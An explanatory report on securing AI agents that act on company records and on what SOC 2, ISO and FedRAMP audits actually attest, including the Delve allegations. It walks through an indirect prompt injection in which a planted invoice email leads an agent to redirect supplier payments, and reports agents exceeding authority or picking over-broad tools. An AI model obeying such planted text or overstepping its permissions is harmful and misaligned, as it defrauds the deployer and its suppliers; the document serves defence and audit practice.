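# Security evaluation and disclosure for AI agents that act on business records

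## What changes when an AI agent can act on a company's records?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human input. Companies now connect agents to the databases that hold their customer, finance, personnel and IT records, and some of these agents can change records as well as read them. A security evaluation tests whether an outsider can make the agent act against the company that uses it. Disclosure is what the vendor, or whoever found a weakness, then tells buyers and the public. Most buyers judge these products by compliance certifications, in which an outside body confirms that an organisation meets a control standard.

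### Systems of record

A system of record is the database a company treats as authoritative for a particular kind of fact. Most companies have several. A customer relationship management tool is often the system of record for customers' names and contact details, according to IBM's *System of record vs. source of truth*. Ivanti's *IT Jargon Explained* also lists the personnel platform for employees and their employment status; the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system for financial data; and the IT service management tool for incidents, changes and service requests.

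Because the record is authoritative, other systems copy from it without checking it again. A payment run, for example, takes each supplier's bank account number from the finance system's vendor file. If the number is wrong, the money goes to the wrong place, but the payment still looks correct because it matches the record. A wrong entry in the personnel system can stop someone's pay or leave a former employee's login working. Companies also pool data from several systems of record for analysis, so the same error can appear in management reports. Auditors compare payments with these records too, so a false entry can make a false payment look properly supported.

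### How an agent carries out a task

Microsoft's Payables Agent, which processes supplier invoices in the accounting product Business Central, is a real example. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, a background task watches a mailbox, and the arrival of an email with a PDF attachment triggers a job. In the retrieval step that follows, a text-recognition service extracts the contents of the PDF, and the agent looks for the supplier in the company's vendor list.

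The software around the model, which engineers call a harness, then assembles text from the agent's standing instructions, the retrieved material and a description of the available actions, and sends it to the model. The model returns text proposing the next step. The harness turns that proposal into a tool call, such as a search or a change to a field, so the model never touches the database directly. The harness feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In Microsoft's product, the agent opens pages, selects actions and enters data much as a human user would, and nobody has programmed the order of the steps in advance. The job ends with a write to the system of record (here a draft purchase invoice) and a log of what happened.

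Every tool call runs under some identity, and that identity's permissions determine whether the call succeeds. The Payables Agent has its own user account, so its changes are recorded under its own name, as Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* explains. Other agents run under the account of the employee who started them, or under a shared service account. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, observes that developers often give an agent far wider access than its task needs because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working. RK adds that many teams do not log an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to reconstruct an incident.

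The flexibility that makes an AI agent useful can also lead it to exceed its authority, even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would process the same invoices if a subscription to a document-signing service were about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks someone. The conventional program stops because renewal is outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help it finish the invoices, and try to pay. The supplier and the amount might both be within its limits, even though nobody authorised the contract.

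### Who controls what

Three parties share control of an enterprise agent. The model developer trains the language model and so determines how readily it follows a suspicious instruction. The platform vendor turns the model into a product by adding standing instructions, tools, a permission system and logs. The deployer is the company that configures the agent and uses it on its own records.

Microsoft is the platform vendor for the Payables Agent, and the model comes through its Azure OpenAI Service, which supplies OpenAI's models. According to an earlier version of the FAQ, which Microsoft published during the preview period, the agent's instructions are in the product's code, where users cannot see them. But an administrator can pick the mailbox, decide whether a person must review each email before the agent drafts anything, name the supervisors and assign the permissions, according to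 Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent*. The default permissions cover only what invoice processing requires, but an administrator can copy that set, alter it and add others, so two customers can run agents with quite different powers.

One firm may hold two of the roles, as OpenAI does by training models and selling workspace agents built on them. OpenAI says the customer's administrators control which apps and actions are available, and the people who build individual agents set the approval rules within those limits. Actions that write data need human approval by default.

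OpenAI's enterprise guide divides responsibility along similar lines. When a provider operates the platform, it takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers' data separate. The deployer remains responsible for which data the agent may access, how much authority it has, and when a person must approve its actions. However, a deployer cannot retrain the model, and a vendor cannot stop a customer from granting too much access. A test of the product as shipped may reveal little about an installation with wider permissions.

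### Indirect prompt injection

When an agent handles an emailed invoice, the model receives the agent vendor's instructions, the company's records and the sender's email as one stream of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system exploits this by writing something that the agent will later read and the model will treat as an instruction. If the agent then carries out the attacker's task, the attacker has hijacked it.

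*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's data separately so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because its whole input is a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, from which it predicts the next token.

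Developers label some parts of the input as the user's request and others as material from a tool. This labeling is good practice, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that it is not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*: the model's internal identification of who is speaking depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label.

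Training has helped against crude attempts. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, most models followed a plain planted command in 2% of trials or fewer. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible requests. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will have trouble catching a message that reads like ordinary business. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way engineers eliminated database injection. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI took much the same view about its browser agent in December 2025, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

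David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. If some risk of confusion always remains, it makes sense to use ordinary software controls, which do not depend on the model's judgement, to limit what the deputy can do.

### Least privilege

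The oldest such limit is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to agents at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the call (which record, which recipient, what amount), how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority passes to any helper agent. For example, an invoice agent might need to read a supplier's record but not edit it. If it must edit the record, it might need access to the address field but not the bank account.

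*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task calls for them. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on agentic AI. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, listed privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

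A company also can't count on the model to choose the narrower tool by itself. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each do the job, three with narrow powers and three with broader ones. Six of the models used a broader tool than they needed in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models used broad tools more often after temporary faults, such as a dropped connection. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but chose one in 35 cases after two narrow tools had failed. Newer models may well do better. The experiment involved no attacker, so it measures which tools models tend to choose, not how well they resist manipulation. That tendency still matters because a hijacked agent can use whatever access it holds.

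David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company would not let a stranger who sends an email edit its vendor file, so an agent reading that email should not be able to edit the file either. The rule's simplicity is appealing, but it prohibits much of what companies buy agents to do.

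Tight limits can also wrongly refuse actions, cause delays and burden users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting these effects alongside the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to score such limits.

### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads supplier emails, processes the invoices and can change suppliers' bank details in the finance system. A company might plausibly let an agent change bank details, since suppliers do switch banks and updating the records is tedious. But this goes beyond what Microsoft allows its Payables Agent to do by default. That agent prepares drafts but never posts an invoice, and any new vendor record it creates stays blocked until a person releases it. Microsoft explains that staff usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department,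 and that in many places a successful audit depends on this check.

An attack on the more powerful agent could work like this. Someone sends the accounts mailbox a message that appears to concern an existing supplier. The message or its attachment contains text, written for the agent, saying that the supplier's bank account has changed and the record needs updating. The email triggers the agent, which retrieves the supplier's record and passes everything to the model. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and proposes the change. The finance system confirms that the agent's account is allowed to edit vendor records and accepts the new account number. The log records an authorised user making a permitted change. Days later, the payment run pays the supplier's genuine, properly approved invoices into the attacker's account. The company may find out only when the real supplier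 asks why it has not been paid.

The attack described here relies on real invoices, so nobody has to approve a fake one. The attacker also never logs in to anything or steals a password.

Fraudsters already deceive people in the same way. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to redirect money, caused $3 billion in reported losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. CyberScoop reported that wire transfers made up most of the losses. Some of these criminals have begun to target AI agents too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The messages carried invoices for about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. They put the usual pressure on the human reader and also contained hidden instructions for any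 AI agent that might process the email.

Finance departments have long split duties as a safeguard, so that the person who edits the vendor file does not also release payments. An agent can undo this separation without anyone deciding to end it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives one agent access to email, procurement, the ERP system and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

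### Measuring what a deployment puts at risk

OpenAI's enterprise guide proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: which records and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send information or money. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

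The table applies them to the accounts-payable agent in two configurations. In one, changes to bank details take effect immediately and payments run automatically. In the other, an employee must confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

| Measure | Changes take effect at once | An employee confirms each change by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Supplier emails, invoices and the vendor file, including bank details | The same |
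| Effective blast radius | Misdirected payments to any supplier in the file | False change requests and wasted staff time; a misdirected payment only if the phone check also fails |
| Maximum completed effect | Money in the attacker's account | A change request awaiting a decision |

The telephone call removes most of the danger without changing what the agent can access or do. Other human approvals may achieve less. A manager who signs off the payment run sees familiar suppliers and correct amounts and has no reason to look at the account numbers, so the approval is hardly an independent check on where the money goes. OpenAI therefore advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it touches and the destination.

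Requiring approval for one action also does not control the others. If the company later lets this agent answer suppliers by email, an attacker could plant an instruction to send out other suppliers' bank details, and the phone check would not apply. The maximum completed effect would then be an irreversible leak. OpenAI similarly notes that when an agent summarises customer cases, approval before sending does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records, and the data may leave by another permitted route.

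An administrator can determine the reachable surface from the agent's settings. The effective blast radius is harder to establish because it depends on whether the controls hold when someone tries to bypass them. OpenAI advises putting malicious instructions into the material the agent retrieves, following the attempt to the affected system, and confirming that the control stops the harm there.

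## What does a compliance certification attest?

A company choosing an agent product can seldom test it with attacks before signing the contract, so it asks the vendor for compliance certifications instead. For business software sold in the United States, that mostly means a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. No regulator requires one, but ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a free guide for practitioners, describes the report as effectively mandatory for software firms that sell to large American buyers.

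The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2 reports, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is an attestation, because it ends in an accountant's opinion. Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains that this opinion covers only the controls in scope and the stated period. The opinion does not guarantee that the company has no security problems.

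### How a SOC 2 examination works

The vendor's management first writes a description of its system: the service, the infrastructure, software, people and data behind it, the promises made to customers, and any serious incidents that resulted from failed controls. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The auditor then examines those claims. A comparison of SOC reports, published by the Department of Labor (2022), lists two sets of criteria for this examination. The AICPA's description criteria apply to management's account of the system, and its Trust Services Criteria apply to the controls.

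The vendor's management sets the boundary of the system being examined. A vendor that sells both an accounting product and an agent can commission a report on the accounting product alone, so a buyer has to check whether the report names the agent. If another company supplies the language model, the vendor can also leave that company's controls out of the examination. The system description in the report then lists the controls the vendor assumes its supplier has.

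The Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 examination includes security, which Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) calls foundational, and the vendor's management chooses whether to add the others. A vendor can therefore leave out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, and so is highly relevant to an agent that edits business records.

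Each criterion states a broad objective. Under CC6.3, for example, a company should grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, with least privilege and the separation of duties in mind. As Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, the AICPA does not define the controls that achieve this. A company's management writes its own controls, such as "system owners review all user access every quarter". The AICPA supplies points of focus, short notes on what a control might address, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not cover every point, provided they materially meet the criterion. Two vendors can therefore satisfy the same criterion with controls of quite different strength.

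The auditor then gathers evidence by interviewing staff, watching them work, inspecting records and sometimes repeating a control. When a control operates many times a year, the auditor usually takes a sample. If a vendor created 300 user accounts, the auditor might pick 25 and ask to see the approval for each. For a quarterly review, inspecting two of the year's four might be enough. The AICPA proposed changes to its general attestation standards in 2026. In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, Bright Defense says these could lead auditors to pay more attention to the reliability of such evidence.

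A missing approval counts as an exception. The auditor records it in the report beside the test that revealed it, and management can add a response. An exception does not necessarily change the overall opinion, since another control may achieve the same objective. If the exceptions mean that the vendor did not meet a criterion, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, in a severe case, issues an adverse one. A buyer who only confirms that a report exists will not learn about the exceptions, management's responses or the auditor's opinion.

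In a clean report, the auditor concludes that the controls gave reasonable assurance that the vendor would meet its own service commitments and system requirements, judged by the chosen criteria. What the auditor examines therefore depends partly on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised only to keep unauthorised people away from customer data, the auditor has little reason to ask whether an outsider could deceive an authorised agent.

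The opinion also assumes that each customer operates certain controls that the vendor's design relies on, which the report lists as "complementary user entity controls". A common one is removing the accounts of employees who leave. Cloud providers divide duties in a similar way. *New whitepaper available*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduces guidance for companies pursuing SOC 2 under the AWS shared responsibility model. For an agent, the customer's controls might include limiting its permissions and requiring human approval of sensitive changes. A customer who never reads the report's list may be relying on a safeguard that nobody operates.

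### Type I, Type II and SOC 3

A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of a vendor's controls at a single date, so the vendor could have introduced them just a month before. A Type II report covers a period, often three to twelve months, and also addresses whether the controls worked throughout it. Only the Type II report includes the auditor's tests of how the controls operated and the results of those tests.

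A SOC 3 report is a short, public version of a SOC 2 report. It uses the same criteria and includes the auditor's opinion, but omits the detailed list of controls, tests and results. Someone who downloads one from a vendor's trust centre (the web page where it posts security documents) cannot see whether the auditor found exceptions.

The AICPA's rules restrict who may read the full SOC 2 report. The auditor addresses it to people who know enough about the service, its controls and the customer's duties to interpret it, such as customers, prospective customers and regulators. A reader without that knowledge could mistake a clean opinion for a general statement that the product is secure. Vendors also commonly ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first, because the report describes their defences in some detail.

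### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to handle security risk. The organisation decides which teams and services the system covers, assesses the risks and chooses how to deal with each one. It then compares its choices with the 93 reference controls in the standard's Annex A, and records in a statement of applicability which controls it needs and why it has left out the rest. According to Control Institute's *Audit Criteria*, auditors assess the system against clauses 4 to 10 of the standard and the Annex A controls selected in that statement.

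A certification body carries out the audit. If the certificate is accredited, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, has checked that the certification body is competent. The auditor first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to find out whether the organisation follows its own system. The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, and there is a full audit before renewal.

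The buyer receives much less detail than a SOC 2 Type II report provides. The certificate names the organisation and describes the scope in a line or two, but does not describe the auditor's tests. The statement of applicability is more informative, though a buyer usually has to ask for it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. They must assess the risks of their AI systems and consider how those systems could affect individuals and society. Its own Annex A lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and event logs, and organisations again select from them in a statement of applicability. Certification and surveillance follow the same cycle.

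An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on an agent's product page concerns the company's process for managing AI. The auditor may well examine records about the agent to see how the company applies that process, but the certificate does not rate the agent. A company could run a sound process, decide that some risk of the agent being hijacked was acceptable, and keep its certificate.

### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, covers cloud services that US federal agencies use. It prescribes the security controls, whereas a company largely chooses its own under SOC 2 and the ISO standards. FedRAMP's established process draws on a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Special Publication 800-53, and groups them into baselines, with stricter baselines for services where a breach could do more harm.

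Under FedRAMP's established process, known as Revision 5, an independent assessor tests the controls on the service itself, within a documented boundary. A federal agency then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must keep scanning for vulnerabilities afterwards and be reassessed every year. Of the four schemes, FedRAMP comes closest to examining a product, but its authorisation does not cover an agent that the vendor runs outside the boundary. Since 2025 FedRAMP has also been developing a faster route, 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

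### Where technical testing enters

The table sets out what each scheme examines and which provisions concern technical testing.

| Scheme | Object examined | Provisions on technical testing |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a system that management defines | CC7.1 expects procedures for finding new vulnerabilities, and CC8.1 expects the company to test system changes. Points of focus mention vulnerability scans (CC7.1) and penetration tests (CC4.1) |
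| ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation's process for managing security risk | Annex A 8.8 covers evaluating exposure to technical vulnerabilities; 8.29 covers security testing during development and acceptance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's process for managing AI risk | Annex A.6.2.4 covers defining and documenting how the organisation verifies and validates an AI system |
| FedRAMP, Revision 5 | A particular cloud service | RA-5 requires vulnerability scanning. CA-8 requires penetration testing, at least once a year |

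A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined system. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), the version with the 2022 points of focus, lists it as one of several ways management might evaluate its controls, along with internal audits and outside assessments. A company need not address every point of focus, so a vendor can receive a clean SOC 2 opinion without commissioning a penetration test.

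Many vendors commission a penetration test anyway and list it as a control. EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* quotes the usual wording: "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated". To check this control, the auditor asks for the testers' report and evidence that the vendor fixed the problems it lists, but does not repeat the attack. If the testers spent their time on the login page and the network and never sent the agent a malicious document, the control still passes.

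EY, which audits such controls, thinks a description that brief may no longer satisfy customers. It recommends continuous automated checks, periodic tests by skilled people, exercises in which testers pursue an attacker's objective, and targeted assessments of new systems before release. However, EY is concerned with attackers using AI to combine small flaws in ordinary software into a serious break-in. A vendor could follow all of this advice and still overlook prompt injection if the testers' instructions didn't include it.

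The ISO standards also let organisations choose what to test. A software firm can meet control 8.29 of ISO/IEC 27001 with code scanning and conventional security tests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own criteria for verifying an AI system, and it might focus on whether an invoice agent reads totals correctly. It could equally choose to test the agent by attacking it, but the standard does not require this.

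FedRAMP requires the assessor to carry out a penetration test. The programme's 2022 guidance for the test sets out six routes of attack, including reaching one customer's data from another customer's account and getting in through the provider's staff. None of the six involves planting instructions in material that a language model will read. An assessor could add that test for a service that contains an agent, so a federal buyer would need to check the test plan for it.

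### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA has no AI-specific Trust Services Criteria in force. In August 2026 Tevora, a SOC 2 auditor, confirmed that the 2017 criteria were still current, with points of focus revised in 2022. The revision did not change the criteria, according to EY (2022). It came out before companies commonly gave AI agents access to their records.

In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria for comment. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft contains new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and "prompt manipulation", which presumably includes prompt injection. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, so most buyers will not see a report that had to use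 them until 2028. Vendors may adopt them sooner.

The AI material appears as points of focus. Unless the AICPA also makes them mandatory, a vendor could satisfy the new criteria without a control aimed at prompt manipulation, though the auditor would have a clear reason to ask about one. The AICPA is also revising the criteria for the system description, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November.

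In the meantime, audit firms are fitting AI into the existing framework. Baker Tilly advises companies to add AI-specific risks to the risk assessment that SOC 2 already requires. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and auditors, covers how to describe AI in the report and whether the audit team has the skills to examine it. A careful vendor with a curious auditor can therefore already produce a SOC 2 report that covers prompt injection, but another vendor's SOC 2 report can omit it.

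Auditors can give reasonable assurance about the controls around an AI system but not about its output, according to April 2026 guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co, quoted by stateofai.pages.dev. Output includes an agent's decision to change a bank account number. *A&A Focus recap* (Arman, 2025) reports that Cathy Cobey, who leads EY's work on responsible AI, suggested in 2025 that assurance would probably need new frameworks for AI outcomes as well as governance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has since partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with that company's own standard, AIUC-1.

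### An access review that passes while the agent is hijacked

Suppose a company processes invoices for its clients with an accounts-payable agent that can change suppliers' bank details. The company has its own SOC 2 Type II report covering January to December. One of its controls under CC6.3 reads: "Access to the finance system is reviewed quarterly, and access that is no longer needed is removed."

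The auditor selects the reviews for March and September. For each, the company produces a list of every account with access, the finance manager's signed decision on each account, and the tickets for the accounts it closed. The auditor confirms that the lists are complete and that staff closed those accounts. The agent's account appears on both lists, with a named owner and a documented reason for editing the vendor file. The manager approved it both times, and the auditor writes "no exceptions noted".

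In May, an attacker emails the agent an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account, and the agent makes the change. The access review could not have prevented this, because the agent's account had permission to edit the vendor file. The review checks who has that permission, not whose instructions the agent follows when it makes an edit. All the evidence is genuine, and inspecting all four reviews instead of two would have produced the same result.

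An agent that works under an employee's login is even harder to spot. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (三村, 2026), a Japanese article on blind spots in SOC 2 access management, examines agents that use human identities and recommends that companies rethink permissions, logs and the retirement of old accounts. In the quarterly review, the finance manager would see a colleague's name beside the access that colleague needs, but nothing to show that software that reads emails from strangers uses the same account.

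Stronger controls within the same SOC 2 framework could have stopped the theft. CC6.3 refers to least privilege, so the manager might have asked why the agent needed to edit bank details. The company might also have required an employee to phone the supplier before any new account number took effect. The auditor would then have sampled the year's changes, looked for a record of each call, and reported any sampled change without one as an exception. That test would give buyers useful evidence about the phone check, but the auditor still would not have tried to hijack the agent.

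## How reliable are certifications as evidence of security?

A buyer who relies on a SOC 2 report assumes that the auditor looked at the evidence before forming an opinion. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that auditors had not done this for hundreds of reports arranged through a startup called Delve.

### The Delve case

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. Delve gathers a customer's policies and evidence, and outside auditors sign the reports. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after leaving MIT. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In January 2026 Kocalar claimed it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

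The accuser, writing under the name DeepDelver, claimed to work for a former Delve customer. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) says the affair began in December 2025, when someone emailed several hundred customers to say that a public Google spreadsheet linked to their confidential reports. People at several of the companies then pooled what they knew. They had 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II reports, which cover a period of time. A text search found the same sentence about endpoint security in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. Customers appeared to have supplied only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

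DeepDelver also reproduces an email in which Kaushik acknowledged that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. Kaushik called the accusations of fraud false and assured customers that their reports were valid.

Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud. Delve describes its document templates as only starting points, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of a TechCrunch article. Two honest companies could describe the same control in the same words. The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain this way. DeepDelver found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion, although the customer had not yet described its own company. All 259 Type II files stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer during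 the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be only about 7%.

However, these files were drafts, so an auditor could in principle have done the work and then replaced the placeholder text. DeepDelver alleges that auditors signed the text essentially unchanged, but the drafts alone cannot prove this. Settling this would require comparing the signed reports with the auditors' working papers.

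In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Infinity Compliance reports that Delve also wrote, "We have never signed an audit report," and said that independent auditors are responsible for the final certifications. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, Delve dropped some audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Kaushik conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which admits to poor quality but not to fabrication. The allegations were still unproven in May 2026, according to Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026).

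Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the certifications were flawed, liability might fall on the Delve customers that had relied on them. Chio writes that at least one listed company had reportedly cited a Delve-arranged report in its filings to the US securities regulator.

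In a separate security breach, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to language models, and used it to reach Mercor, a supplier of AI training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor confirmed the breach. One of the resulting lawsuits names Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve, which had handled the maker's certification, according to a Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. LiteLLM has since left Delve for its competitor Vanta (Simplify, *Delve Technologies*). The breach does not show that the certification was false, since an honest SOC 2 report does not guarantee that nobody will break in.

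### Who checks the auditors

American accounting firms check one another's work through peer review, which each firm undergoes every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Pearlman writes in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. The firm can therefore sign many SOC 2 reports before anyone inspects one.

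In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that examining a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may now select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners, and compare the reports for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A firm that fails the review may have to let outsiders review its completed work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* adds that AICPA staff planned to contact review leaders directly from 1 June. The article does not name Delve, but the comparison of reports resembles DeepDelver's text search.

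The AICPA's draft revisions to the SOC 2 criteria cover vendors' controls and system descriptions rather than how auditors work, so peer review remains the main check on whether an auditor did the work.

### Why a weak audit can sell

The company under audit chooses the auditor and pays the fee. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested how much it matters that companies hire their own auditors, although in a different industry. The study covered 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired their own pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely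 that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of the repeat measurements. An inspector can also check smokestack pollution by measuring it, but no single measurement can establish whether a system is secure.

Compliance software adds another commercial relationship, between the auditor and the software vendor. The vendor may refer most of the auditor's clients, sell the audit as part of a package, or set the audit's deadline. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 article on professional ethics, warns that each of these can threaten the auditor's independence. The auditor must set the audit fee, and independence may suffer if a third party effectively controls it. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to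 the evidence.

In February 2026, weeks before the Delve allegations became public, *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* in the Journal of Accountancy described vendors that promised compliance in weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some cheap reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with the cheap auditors and so has an interest in criticizing them, but the remark suggests that the problem extends beyond one startup. Writing in *Boardroom* in June, Kelly (2026) urged company boards to question the reliability of low-cost "audit mills".

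DeepDelver's account of buying from Delve shows how these pressures look to a customer. Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 package, then dropped the price to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. DeepDelver says the penetration test never took place and that Delve called an automated vulnerability scan sufficient. The customer's trust page still claimed a penetration test, and the page was ready to publish before the customer had done any compliance work. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* also relays DeepDelver's finding that 321 of 322 public Delve trust pages displayed identical sets of controls.

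DeepDelver admits that the customer knew its policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to rewrite them. When Delve's software gave false answers to a buyer's questionnaire, the customer said nothing because it wanted to close deals, and for a while the report helped it close them.

By DeepDelver's account, quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the seller lost several deals because it could not answer honestly. This is one seller's experience, but if buyers check only that a report exists, a careful audit costs the vendor more than a careless one without earning more sales. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary by Lazzarotti, tells companies not to treat the SOC 2 report as a box to tick.

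### Are certified organisations more secure?

The Delve allegations, even if true, concern one company's customers. Several studies have examined more broadly whether certification is associated with better security. Most are old, and none of those described here covers SOC 2 reports or AI agents.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) compared websites that held a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with other popular sites. An independent service had tested the sites for problems such as spyware and junk email. By this measure, about 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman attributed the difference to adverse selection, because a seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that have trouble winning trust in other ways. The data date from 2006, and a SOC 2 examination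 demands much more than TRUSTe did, but the comparison fits better as SOC 2 reports become cheaper and easier to get.

Payment-card security permits a more direct test, because merchants that accept cards online must meet a shared standard, PCI DSS, and approved companies scan their websites for flaws. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop with 35 relevant vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off, and submitted it to six scanning services. None fully followed the scanning guidelines. Although the scheme centres on a technical test, some services certified the shop while it still had major vulnerabilities that the researchers had planted. The researchers then ran a lighter scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them. The study measured violations of the standard, not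 thefts, and scanners may have improved in the seven years since.

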